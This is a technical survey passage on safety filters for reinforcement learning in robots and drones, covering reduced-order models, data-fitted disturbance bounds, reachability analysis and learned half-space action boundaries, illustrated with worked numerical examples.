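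The learned map can fail in the same way. The rule that assigns states to cells comes entirely from the first simulation, and new data change only the cells' probabilities. If the real drone behaves too differently from the simulated one, safe and unsafe states share cells, and more data cannot separate them.

This approach avoids the problem of many action dimensions. It decides only which controller flies the drone, so it doesn't have to describe a set of safe actions, and the map doesn't depend on the number of motors. The disadvantage is that the agent loses all control near the edge of the safe region, even when its actions would have been safe.

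### Reduced-order models for legged robots

Later work on legged robots simplifies the commands as well as the state. A walking controller can turn a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate into movements of all the joints, so a safety filter placed above it has to check only those three numbers. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this for a humanoid with 23 motorised joints, and Li uses the same three commands in a filter that works from camera images and laser scans.

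The filter relies on a reduced-order model, an abstract model with far fewer variables than the robot. In the model used by Yang and colleagues, the robot is a point with a heading:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,(u_k + d_k).$$

The vector $x_k$ contains the position and heading, $u_k$ contains the three commands, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. The equation does not include legs, feet or balance, so the disturbance $d_k$ has to account for every difference between the commanded and actual motion.

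A guarantee for the point carries over to the robot only if the robot follows its commands quickly enough. Suppose the filter limits the commanded speed towards a wall to 1 metre per second for each metre of remaining distance. The robot is 1 metre away, moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, and its acceleration is proportional to the gap between its commanded and actual speed. If the constant of proportionality is 5 per second, the robot slows down in time to avoid the wall. If it is 1 per second, the robot reaches the wall after 1.2 seconds and would overshoot it by 0.3 metres, although every command was safe for the point.

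Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, derive a general condition of this kind. Let $h$ be the safety margin, $\alpha$ the rate at which the filter lets the margin shrink, $V$ a measure of the tracking error (a different quantity from the value $V(s)$ above) and $\lambda$ the rate at which this error decays. The robot stays safe if $\lambda > \alpha$ and it starts in a state where

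$$(\lambda - \alpha)\,h - \gamma V \ge 0,$$

where the constant $\gamma$ expresses how strongly tracking errors reduce the margin. A robot that starts close to an obstacle must therefore already be following its commands well. The full robot has fewer permitted starting states than the point, which is another form of conservatism.

The condition also assumes that the tracking error eventually disappears. Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this never happens in practice. They tested a one-legged hopping robot with 16 state variables, which the filter treated as a point on a plane. With the filter alone, the robot broke the safety limit several times while crossing a set of obstacles. They then trained a neural network in simulation to predict how much extra margin the robot needs in each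 state. With this margin added, the robot stayed within the limit for the whole run. The predicted margin rose whenever the robot was in the air, where it cannot change its speed.

The humanoid had similar trouble with a filter that ignored the disturbance. The robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach its goal, depending on how the filter was tuned. Yang and colleagues recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a model to predict the disturbance from the last four states and commands. With this model, the filter corrects each command for the average error and keeps the robot farther from the obstacle when the error is hard to predict. The robot then passed the obstacle without contact. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how well the learned model describes the robot's errors.

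A filter that uses a reduced-order model cannot prevent accidents that involve variables the model leaves out. The humanoid's model represents the robot as a point, so it cannot represent a fall or an elbow hitting a shelf. The three commands also limit the robot to a three-dimensional part of the 23-dimensional space of joint commands. That is enough for walking around people, but a robot that has to pull in an arm to pass an obstacle needs a filter that acts on the joints. *FAITH* (2026) describes such a filter for a humanoid with 29 joints, but the filter has no formal safety guarantee.

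## Fitting the abstract model to measured data

The check on the cart rejected safe actions because the engineers assumed a disturbance bound of 0.3 when the true bound was 0.05. They could have measured it. Measuring the bound is the most cautious way to use data, because the equations, the reachable sets and the proof stay the same, and the data determine only how much uncertainty the proof has to allow for.

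Suppose the cart is at 0.5 and takes the action 0.1. The equation predicts a position of 0.6 and the sensor reads 0.63, so the disturbance was 0.03. In general, the disturbance at step $k$ is

$$w_k = x_{k+1} - f(x_k, a_k),$$

where $f$ is the model without its disturbance term. After a few thousand steps, the largest recorded disturbance is 0.05, and the engineers set the bound to 0.06 to leave some margin. The check recomputes its reachable sets and now accepts the actions from −1 to 0.44, where it used to stop at 0.2. With many action dimensions the gain is much larger. For 29 carts on separate rails, the check used to keep 0.4 per cent of the safe volume, and it now keeps about 82 per cent.

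A bound that depends on the state can recover even more actions. On the bumpy rail, with its extra term $0.25\sin(5x)$, a single bound for all positions still has to be 0.3. But recordings near position 0.9 would show that the bumps there always push the cart back, by 0.19 to 0.29. A check that uses this range can accept actions up to 0.29 at that position, while the single bound rules out all actions above −0.2.

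A bound fitted to the recordings may be too small, because the cart could later meet a larger disturbance than any recorded. Methods for fitting the bound differ mainly in what they assume about unrecorded disturbances.

### Gaussian processes and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues published an early version of this idea in 2014, and Fisac and colleagues presented a general framework in 2019. According to Hadjiloizou and colleagues, this work treats the disturbance as an unknown function of the state, models that function with a Gaussian process, and recomputes the safe states with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability whenever the model changes.

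A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance at every state, including states the system has never visited. The engineer chooses a typical size $s$ for the disturbance and a length $\ell$ over which it changes noticeably. After one exact measurement $d$ at position $x_1$, a common version of the method predicts, at position $x$,

$$\text{mean} = \rho\, d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = e^{-(x-x_1)^2/(2\ell^2)}.$$

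The standard deviation is zero at $x_1$ and returns to $s$ far from it, so the safety check becomes conservative again where data are missing.

How quickly this happens depends on $\ell$. On the bumpy rail, a measurement at position 0 shows no disturbance. With $s = 0.15$ and $\ell = 1$, the model's limit on the disturbance at position 0.3 is 0.13 (three standard deviations), but the bumps there cause a disturbance of 0.25. With $\ell = 0.2$ the limit is 0.43, which is high enough to include it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) objects that guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions that are nearly impossible to validate by experiment.

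The other drawback is computing time. Shih, Meier and Rai report in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that one such method takes about two seconds to recompute the safe set of a system with only two state variables. The method also assumes that the disturbance does not depend on the action, which is wrong for a robot arm carrying an unknown load because the prediction error changes with the motor torque.

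Shih and colleagues avoid the recomputation for robots whose equations are known except for a number such as the mass of a load. In simulation, they train a single safety policy that takes the state and this number as inputs. While the robot runs, regression on its recorded motion estimates the number and its standard deviation. The program then simulates the safety policy for many values within two standard deviations of the estimate. If the robot keeps enough clearance in every simulation, the agent may take any action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. For a simulated car with three state variables, one update of the safety value takes 0.056 seconds.

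The car drove at 2 metres per second, while the program's initial estimate was 1.8. When the program kept this estimate throughout, the car turned too late and hit an obstacle. When the program used a cautious range of speeds and never updated it, the car turned so early that it missed its goal. When the program used data to narrow the range, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

Updating raised the share of trials without a collision from 85 to 99.5 per cent for a robot arm with two joints, but only from 27.5 to 39.5 per cent for one with three. These trials began from difficult positions and with a very uncertain load. The safety policy for the three-joint arm was probably poor, and a better estimate of the load cannot make up for that. The method's safety theorem also requires the program to simulate the true value exactly, which will almost never happen for a continuous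 quantity such as mass.

### Reachset-conformant identification

Another approach is to take an existing model and add uncertainty until its reachable sets contain every measurement. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) credits Althoff and Dolan with introducing this idea in 2012. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses such models to screen control problems before anyone trains an agent on them.

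Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, turn the fitting into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The engineer supplies the equations and a list of generators, which fix the directions in which the initial state, the commands, the disturbance and the sensor readings may deviate. The program chooses only the lengths $\alpha$ of these generators:

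$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \gamma\alpha \quad \text{such that the model can explain every recorded trajectory.}$$

The weights $\gamma$ represent how much each generator enlarges the reachable sets, so the program finds the explanation of the data that adds the least conservatism. The cart has only one generator, so the solution is the largest recorded disturbance. A pendulum in the paper has five generators.

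A model can "explain" a trajectory in a looser or stricter sense. Reachset conformance requires each measurement to lie in the reachable set for its own time step. Suppose a single push of unknown direction moves a pendulum's angle to either $-a$ or $a$, where it stays for the next two readings. Both reachable sets then contain both angles, so a recording that jumps from $a$ to $-a$ passes, although the model cannot produce it. Trace conformance requires one run of the model to match all the measurements. Simulation conformance is stricter still and requires the model to reproduce every recorded change of the full state. A safety check that proves statements about position and velocity together needs simulation conformance, but for a simulated quadrotor in a vertical plane, this made the reachable sets 1.67 times as large per dimension as reachset conformance did.

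Lützow and colleagues also derive how likely the model is to explain a new trajectory. On average over possible data sets, this probability is at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $d$ the number of lengths the program has to choose. The formula holds for any distribution of disturbances, Gaussian or not. With 200 recordings it gives 97.5 per cent for the pendulum and 92 per cent for the quadrotor, which has 16 generators. With 500 recordings of the pendulum, the engineer can be more than 99.9999 per cent confident that the model explains at least 95 per cent of new trajectories.

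The number of generators usually grows with the number of actuators. An industrial robot arm with six joints would have needed at least 24 generators to give every uncertain quantity its own, so the researchers combined some and used 7 or 13. A humanoid with 29 joints could have up to 174 by the same count, and would then need about 3,500 recordings for an average of 95 per cent. This is a lot of data, but the amount needed grows only in proportion to the number of joints.

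### Reachability without equations

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) computes reachable sets for robots whose equations of motion are unknown, using noisy recordings of states, actions and next states. To bound the motion between recorded points, the method needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how quickly the robot's response can change from one state or action to another. If the nearest recorded point is a distance $\delta$ away, the response differs from the recorded one by at most $L\delta$. For example, the bumps on the cart's rail have a slope of at most 1.25, so at a distance of 0.04 from a recording their effect can differ by at most 0.05.

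Selim and colleagues estimate the constant $L$ from samples and acknowledge that the number of samples required grows steeply with the dimension. Both state variables and action dimensions count toward this total. A quadcopter with 12 state variables and four motors has 16 dimensions, and even three values per dimension make 43 million combinations. If the estimate of $L$ is too low, the reachable sets may be too small and the guarantee fails.

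During operation, the agent plans several actions ahead using neural networks that keep learning. The reachable sets depend only on data recorded beforehand, so a badly trained network can make the plans worse but not unsafe. If a plan's reachable set touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan, and if that fails, the robot performs a failsafe manoeuvre. The robot must therefore be able to brake and then stay still. In simulations with a wheeled robot, two kinds of drone and a point mass, the method outperformed several earlier methods for safe learning.

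If the unknown system is linear, a program can track all models that agree with the data. Suppose the cart moves by $b$ times the commanded distance, with $b$ unknown and a disturbance of at most 0.05. If a command of 0.5 moves it by 0.55, then $b$ lies between 1 and 1.2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) uses matrix zonotopes, which represent such ranges for a matrix of unknown numbers.

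A learned model can also replace the equations. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the next state and adds error margins using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin large enough to cover a given share of the errors in test data. The resulting guarantee holds for a fixed number of steps with a chosen probability.

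### Proofs with parameters

Feng and colleagues complete the safety proof before the system runs and leave symbols in it for the numbers they do not yet know. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. If the driver commands an acceleration $u$, the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, with $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. The controller has only bounds for them: a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar\theta$ for $\theta$, and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$ for $\varphi$. Together, $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ limit how much speed the train can gain before the next check, while $\underline\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ determine how hard it can certainly brake. With a maximum braking command of $B$, a train at position $x$ and speed $v$ can certainly stop in time if

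$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)} \le e.$$

Suppose the train moves at 20 metres per second and $B$ is 1 metre per second squared. With the cautious bounds $\underline\theta = 0.5$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.1$, it needs 500 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it needs only 235 metres, so it can keep its speed for longer. The original proof holds for all values of the bounds, so no new one is needed. While the train runs, the safety check only has to insert the current numbers into a formula.

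The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The engineer sets a safety budget for the whole run, such as one in a million, and every update uses up part of it. If an update may be wrong with probability one in 100 million and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a bound from one measurement needs a margin of 1.12. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.11. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the train continues under the same guarantee.

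This only works if the agent decides which measurements to combine without seeing their values. If each of 20 bounds has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the agent keeps the most favourable one, the chance of an error rises to about 18 per cent. The agent also cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because its movements may by then depend on that measurement.

Feng and colleagues compared filters with fixed and updated bounds in simulation. The table shows the reward after training, averaged over three runs, and the number of crashes during training without a filter. No agent crashed with either filter.

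| Task | Reward without filter | Reward with fixed bounds | Reward with updated bounds | Crashes without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varying, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Updating the bounds recovered about half of the lost reward on the hilly track and nearly all of it in the aircraft task. The robot never learned to cross the river with fixed bounds, but with updates it learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge. The absence of crashes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulators satisfied the assumptions of the proofs.

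An expert has to write the model and prove it safe. These tasks required proofs of 32 statements. Software proved 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### The drone in the canyon

In their canyon experiment, Hadjiloizou and colleagues tested a learned bound on a real quadrotor, the small Crazyflie 2.1. Its onboard electronics control its orientation, so the agent commands only thrust, roll angle and pitch angle. A motion-capture system measures the state, which consists of position and velocity.

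At every step, the program subtracts the predicted state from the measured one to obtain the disturbance. A linear regression takes the most recent states and commands, together with the mean and standard deviation of the most recent disturbances, and predicts the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the disturbances over the next few steps. The new disturbance bound runs from $\hat\mu - 3\hat\sigma$ to $\hat\mu + 3\hat\sigma$. With this bound, the program computes one zonotope for the states the drone could reach and another for the states from which it could return. It accepts the agent's action if the first zonotope avoids the walls and lies inside the second. The regression keeps learning during the flight.

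Inside the canyon, the drone's target moved forward 5 centimetres at a time, and only after the drone had held its position steadily for half a second. With the learned bound, rejections were scattered instead of coming in long runs, and the program accepted 63 per cent of actions, compared with 25 per cent with the fixed bound.

This measures how often the agent was allowed to act, and is weak evidence of how well it learned to fly. The agent was training to imitate the conventional controller that replaced it after each rejection, so there was no better way of flying for it to discover. The actions tested also differed between the two sets of flights. An agent that trains more often may propose better actions, which may explain some of the improvement.

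### When the disturbances change

Even if every disturbance is Gaussian and the regression predicts its mean and standard deviation perfectly, 0.27 per cent of disturbances fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. The drone's controller runs at 50 steps per second, so each coordinate of the disturbance would exceed its bound about once every seven seconds. If the disturbances instead follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often, this happens about every 1.4 seconds. The drone will usually survive, since the check allows for the worst case in all directions at once, but the proof does not cover steps where a disturbance exceeds its bound.

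A sudden change is more dangerous, because a regression on recent history cannot predict a push if that history contains no sign of it. Selim and colleagues likewise exclude abrupt changes in the noise, but they point to methods that detect such a change so that the program can compute new reachable sets.

However, detection may come too late. Take the robot that approaches a wall at 4 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its recordings show no disturbance, so the check lets it coast until it is 8 metres away, exactly its stopping distance. If a wind then starts to push it towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second squared, it needs 8.9 metres to stop. Even if the program measures the wind perfectly, it has no verified action left. The induction argument from the first section relies on a bound that never grows. Feng and colleagues guarantee this by only tightening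 their bounds on constants such as $\theta$, which requires $\theta$ to really be constant. This assumption would fail if, for example, the brakes got wet during the journey.

Conditions outside the recorded data cause a similar problem. The coverage formula from Lützow and colleagues applies only if new trajectories come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so its guarantee for a bound fitted indoors doesn't hold outdoors. The filter can also limit the data. If it rejects every action that would bring the drone close to a wall, the drone never records the disturbances there. In both cases, methods with a Lipschitz constant are safer than a single fitted bound, because their uncertainty grows with the distance from the nearest measurement.

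### Conservatism that remains

Better data on the disturbance do not recover safe actions that a check rejects for other reasons. If the cart's check requires a box centred on 0, then even with the exact bound of 0.05 it accepts only actions from −0.45 to 0.45, or 62 per cent of the safe action set. The robot whose backup controller brakes at no more than 0.8 can still use only a fifth of its safe actions, however well its engineers know the wind. Better data reduce the problem of a long look-ahead but do not remove it. Over four steps without correction, the cart's uncertainty now grows to 0.2 instead of 1.2.

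Lützow and colleagues also find the fitted model somewhat conservative. The engineer fixes the generators' directions by hand, and other directions might explain the same data with smaller sets. The method also adds a margin for linearisation errors to keep the guarantee for nonlinear equations. This margin made the quadrotor's reachable sets 7 to 30 per cent larger. Standard reachability programs then add another margin for the same errors.

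With the learned bound, the check still rejected 37 per cent of the agent's actions in the canyon. Some of these would have been dangerous. Others may have been safe actions that the drone could not have reversed in time. The check rejects such actions under any disturbance bound.

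## Learning a boundary in the action space

The methods in the previous section use data to correct an abstract model, which a safety check then uses to compute reachable sets. Other methods learn the boundary of the safe actions directly. For each state, a neural network outputs a flat boundary in the action space, which is a point with one action dimension, a line with two and a plane with three. The filter accepts the actions on one side of the boundary, called a half-space, and replaces any other action with the closest accepted one. A flat boundary needs only one number per action dimension and one more for its position, so a humanoid with 29 action dimensions needs 30 numbers. However, many safe action sets are not half-spaces.

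### The linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced a filter of this kind and called it a safety layer. It monitors physical quantities that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. For each quantity $c_i$, a model predicts the value after the next step:

$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + g_i(s)\cdot a.$$

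Each entry of the vector $g_i(s)$ measures how strongly one action dimension changes the quantity. A neural network computes this vector from the state, so the prediction can depend on the state in complicated ways but is always linear in the action. The network learns from logged transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The log can come from any policy. Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and a network with ten hidden neurons was enough.

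If the model predicts that an action $a$ will push the quantity above its limit $C_i$, the layer executes the closest action that it expects to meet the limit exactly:

$$a^* = a - \lambda_i\, g_i(s), \qquad \lambda_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c_i(s) + g_i(s)\cdot a - C_i}{g_i(s)\cdot g_i(s)}\right).$$

Suppose a data centre is at 24 degrees, its limit is 25, and $g$ is (1, 2). The agent proposes the action (1, 1), which would raise the temperature to 27 degrees. The excess is 2 and $g\cdot g$ is 5, so $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the layer executes (0.6, 0.2), which brings the temperature to 25 degrees. The layer changes the second command more because the temperature is more sensitive to it.

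Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated ball that had to follow a target inside an interval or a cube, and on a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching any walls. Agents with the layer never violated a constraint in ten training runs on each of four tasks. Agents without it often did, even when they lost reward for approaching a boundary. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because touching a wall ended the episode and the others seldom got far enough to earn any reward.

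These results depended on safety margins. In the cube, which had sides of length 1, the layer began to correct the ball 0.1 before the wall. It needs such a margin because it predicts only one step ahead. Its model also predicts that nothing changes when the action is zero, which is wrong for anything already moving. A fixed margin of 8 metres would protect the robot when it approaches a wall at 4 metres per second, but would also restrict it at 1 metre per second, when it could stop within half a metre.

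The layer did much worse in a later comparison. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested it on six tasks. The trained agents violated their constraints in 2.6 to 18.8 per cent of steps, depending on the task, compared with 3.8 to 95.3 per cent without any safeguard. They attribute the layer's violations to the linear model's errors and the short look-ahead. Their test was also harder than the original because the safety signal jumped from 0 to 1 when a violation occurred. A model that is linear in the action can approximate a distance or a temperature much better than such a jump.

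### Several constraints at once

The correction formula assumes that at most one constraint is active, i.e. limits the corrected action. If several constraints require a correction, the layer applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda_i$. For example, if two commands must each be at most 0.5 and the agent proposes (1, 1), the layer may execute (0.5, 1), which is still unsafe.

Dalal and colleagues saw no such problems near corners in their tests. When constraints often meet, they suggest learning a single joint constraint, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that the assumption may fail in complex environments, where several constraints can be active together.

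Correcting an action for one constraint after another is not reliable either, because the second correction can undo the first. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with correcting for all constraints at once on a simulated quadrotor. The filter adjusts three torques under five linear constraints. Four limit the drone's tilt, and the fifth makes its tilt error and rotation die down. At most three independent constraints can limit an action with three dimensions, which leaves 26 combinations of active constraints. The filter tries them all and picks the action closest to the original that satisfies every constraint. On a circular path not used in training, the drone strayed from its course by an average of 4 centimetres with the joint correction and 35 centimetres with sequential corrections.

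Cesareo and colleagues derived the constraints from known equations of motion, so they tested only the correction. Even with the joint correction, the drone tilted as far as 99.9 degrees, past the limit of 60, when it started far from its path. The program found a torque that satisfied all five constraints at every step but did not check whether the motors could deliver it, which may be one reason for the violations.

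Trying every combination of constraints is impractical with many action dimensions. A humanoid with an upper and a lower limit on each of 29 commands has 58 constraints and about 160 quadrillion combinations. General solvers avoid this by improving a first guess step by step. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu et al., 2026) builds ten such steps into a neural network and uses reinforcement learning to find the 30 linear constraints that the solver enforces. The paper tests the filter on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart balances a pole. Under the strongest noise, the cart never violated its limits with this filter, but it did so in up to 9.56 per cent of steps with an ordinary neural network as the filter. None of the systems tested had more than two action dimensions.

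### When a flat boundary is exact

For some systems, a flat boundary is more than an approximation. This requires two conditions. The first is that the equations of motion are linear in the action, apart from a term that does not depend on it:

$$\dot x = f(x) + G(x)\,a.$$

Here $f(x)$ is how the state changes when the action is zero, and $G(x)$ contains the effect of each command. Engineers call such systems control-affine. The second condition is that safety amounts to a single barrier inequality. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is positive inside a control-invariant set and zero on its edge. The inequality $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ lets the margin shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. By the chain rule, this means

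$$\big(\nabla h\, G(x)\big)\,a \;\ge\; -\nabla h\, f(x) - \alpha h(x).$$

In a given state, everything except $a$ is a known number or vector, so the inequality has the form $w\cdot a \ge b$, which describes a half-space. An example is the earlier rule that limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 1 metre per second for each metre of distance, where $\alpha = 1$ per second. The rule does not restrict sideways or backward movement, so the boundary between accepted and rejected velocities is a straight line.

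The half-space contains exactly the actions that satisfy the inequality, but these may not be exactly the safe actions. The engineer chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller value rejects more actions. The boundary can also curve if the agent holds an action for some time. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the hold is short enough, some half-space of actions still keeps the system in the control-invariant set, as long as the safe actions leave a small margin.

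Many models are not linear in the action. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives bicycle and drone models as examples. Uncertainty can also bend the boundary, because if the possible error grows with the size of the command, a safety check has to subtract a larger margin for larger commands.

### Sets that no flat boundary fits

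If the action space is a box, every half-space that contains any action contains at least one corner of the box, because a linear function on a box is largest at a corner. A filter with one flat boundary therefore accepts some combination of extreme commands unless it rejects every action. When the cart from the earlier sections is in the middle of its rail, the safe action set is [−0.95, 0.95], and a single cut cannot remove both −1 and 1 without removing every action. The ball-shaped power limit has the same problem in two or more dimensions, because every corner of the cube lies outside the ball.

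A flat boundary can also exclude nearly all the safe actions. For the quadrotor whose two thrusts must stay within 0.2 of each other, the safe action set is a narrow diagonal strip. One straight cut can isolate at most a small triangle at one end of the strip, containing about 3 per cent of the safe actions. The actions in that triangle all use nearly full thrust or nearly the lowest possible thrust, so the drone could not hover. A second, parallel boundary would solve this.

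Adding boundaries does not help when the safe action set is in separate pieces. Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and can avoid it by steering at least 0.4 to the left or right, on a scale from −1 to 1. A half-space can include only one of these options. When the safe states form a non-convex set, *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly restricts each next state to a convex region around the current one and excludes the other safe states. A learned safety score for every action, such as the one in *FAITH*, allows curved boundaries and separate pieces, but it makes the closest accepted action harder to find.

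### Discriminating hyperplanes

A hyperplane is a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. Lavanakul and colleagues use the term "discriminating hyperplane" for a hyperplane that separates accepted actions from rejected ones. Engineers usually derive such a boundary from a barrier function or from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability values. Lavanakul and colleagues instead train a network to output the hyperplane's $w$ and $b$ directly for each state.

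Their first training method uses labelled examples and requires a known control-invariant set. The program samples random states from this set, samples random actions for each state, and holds each action for a short look-ahead time. An action counts as safe if the system is still in the set at the end. For a pendulum, the researchers used 10,000 states with 300 actions each. During training, they penalised classifying an unsafe action as safe ten times as heavily as an error of the same size in the other direction, and afterwards they moved the boundary slightly towards the safe side. The look-ahead time also affects how cautious the filter is. A simulated car stayed farther from an obstacle with a look-ahead of 1 second than with 0.1 seconds.

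The second method doesn't need such a set and trains the network by reinforcement learning. The network outputs a hyperplane, the program usually draws a random action from the accepted side, and the network receives a reward if the next state satisfies the constraint. Occasionally the program draws from the whole action space, so that the network also learns from actions on the rejected side. This training involves real or simulated constraint violations.

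Lavanakul and colleagues used both kinds of filter to train agents on three CartPole tasks, in which the cart had to stay within 0.5 of the centre. One task was only to balance the pole, another rewarded the cart for staying at 0.4, close to the limit, and the third rewarded speed. Agents using the filter trained on labelled examples never violated the limit, and those using the other filter violated it far less often than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that penalises violations and adjusts the penalty during training. The researchers trained each filter once and used it for all three tasks, whereas the PPO-Lagrangian agents had to learn safety again for each task.

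The results were less clear for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables and six action dimensions. HalfCheetah had no known control-invariant set, so the researchers could test only the filter trained by reinforcement learning. The agent with this filter performed about as well as one without a filter, but it violated the torso height limit about as often as a PPO-Lagrangian agent. It reached states unlike those in the filter's training. Exploration may also have contributed to the violations, because the filter corrected only the policy's average action, and random variation around that average could carry the executed action across the boundary.

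### One vector for each boundary

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) developed this approach into a method called Dyna-SAuR in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that $w$ and $b$ are awkward outputs for a network to learn. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the boundary unchanged, so the network can express each boundary in infinitely many ways. Many other values place the boundary outside the action space, so that either every action is accepted or none is.

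In Dyna-SAuR, the network outputs a vector $u$ with as many entries as the action and a length $|u|$ between 0 and 1. If every command ranges from −1 to 1, the boundary follows from

$$w = \frac{u}{|u|}, \qquad b = (2|u| - 1)\sum_i |w_i|,$$

and the filter accepts an action $a$ if $w\cdot a \ge b$. The direction of $u$ determines which way the boundary faces, and its length determines how much the filter rejects. The sum of the $|w_i|$ is the largest value that $w\cdot a$ can take in the action space, so the boundary always passes through it. Eisele and colleagues prove that every boundary that does so corresponds to exactly one $u$.

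If $u = (0.45, 0.6)$, which has length 0.75, then $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$. The action (1, 1) scores 1.4, so the filter accepts it. The action (0, 0) scores 0, and the filter moves it along $w$ to (0.42, 0.56), which scores 0.7. The action (1, 0) scores 0.6 and also fails. Moving it along $w$ would give (1.06, 0.08), which exceeds the first command's limit, so the filter executes (1, 0.125) instead.

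A vector $u$ of length 0.5 always splits the action space in half, but the effect of other lengths depends on the number of action dimensions. If all entries of $u$ are equal and its length is 0.75, the filter accepts 12.5 per cent of actions in two dimensions, 1.6 per cent in six, and less than one in a million in 29. With many action dimensions, a small change in the length of $u$ can therefore add or remove nearly all accepted actions.

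The mapping does not solve the problem of separate pieces. For the robot with an obstacle ahead, the filter accepts steering commands from 0.4 to 1 when $u = 0.7$ and from −1 to −0.4 when $u = -0.7$. A neural network's output changes continuously with the state, so if the better side to pass on changes from one state to another, $u$ has to go through values near 0 in between. There the filter accepts almost every command, including driving straight on.

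### Training the filter in a learned model

Dyna-SAuR trains the filter by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, so that its early mistakes do no damage. The simulator consists of seven neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the next state, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. If the system leaves the region where uncertainty is low, that counts as a failure, just like a fall.

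At each simulated step, the filter chooses $u$, another program proposes an action, and the filter corrects it if necessary. The filter receives a reward of 1 if the system is still safe and the model's uncertainty is still low. Otherwise it receives −100 and the run ends. Rewards are discounted by 1 per cent per step, so a run that never fails earns a discounted total of 100. The expected total gives a lower bound on the expected time until failure. For example, if it is 50, the system should last at least 138 steps on average, provided the estimate is correct.

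This reward is the same for a strict boundary and a permissive one if both prevent failures. The training objective therefore subtracts a small multiple of $|u|$, which favours the boundary that accepts more actions. If the multiple is too large, the gain from accepting more actions could outweigh the loss from occasional failures.

The filter has to work for any action the agent proposes, but no simulation can cover every possible agent. Half of the proposed actions come from the agent's latest policy with added noise, and the other half are pure noise. Many runs start shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter needs the most training. Others start in states where the agent earned a high reward, because an overly strict filter would do the most harm there.

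Once the filter stops improving, the agent trains with it, both in the simulator and on the real system. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far the filter moves its actions. This penalty addresses problems that projection causes in training. After 40,000 real steps, the program retrains the seven networks on the enlarged data set. Their predictions now agree in a larger region, so the next filter can accept actions that the previous one rejected as too uncertain. The program then trains a new filter and a new policy from scratch, and the cycle repeats.

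This assumes that the networks are accurate wherever they agree. Eisele and colleagues checked this for CartPole on a grid of states, using 32 random actions in each state. Every prediction that the program treated as certain was within 0.01 of the true next state. The networks were also accurate in a much larger region that the program treated as uncertain, so the filter rejected some actions it could have accepted.

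### CartPole and Walker

The experiments used simulations in place of the real system. One was a version of CartPole in which the cart has to reach a goal near the end of its track, and the other was Walker, a two-legged robot.

| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 17 |
| Action dimensions | 1 | 6 |
| Failure | Cart more than 4.8 from the centre, or pole tilted by more than 0.42 radians | Height outside 0.8 to 1.2, or torso tilted by more than 0.9 radians |
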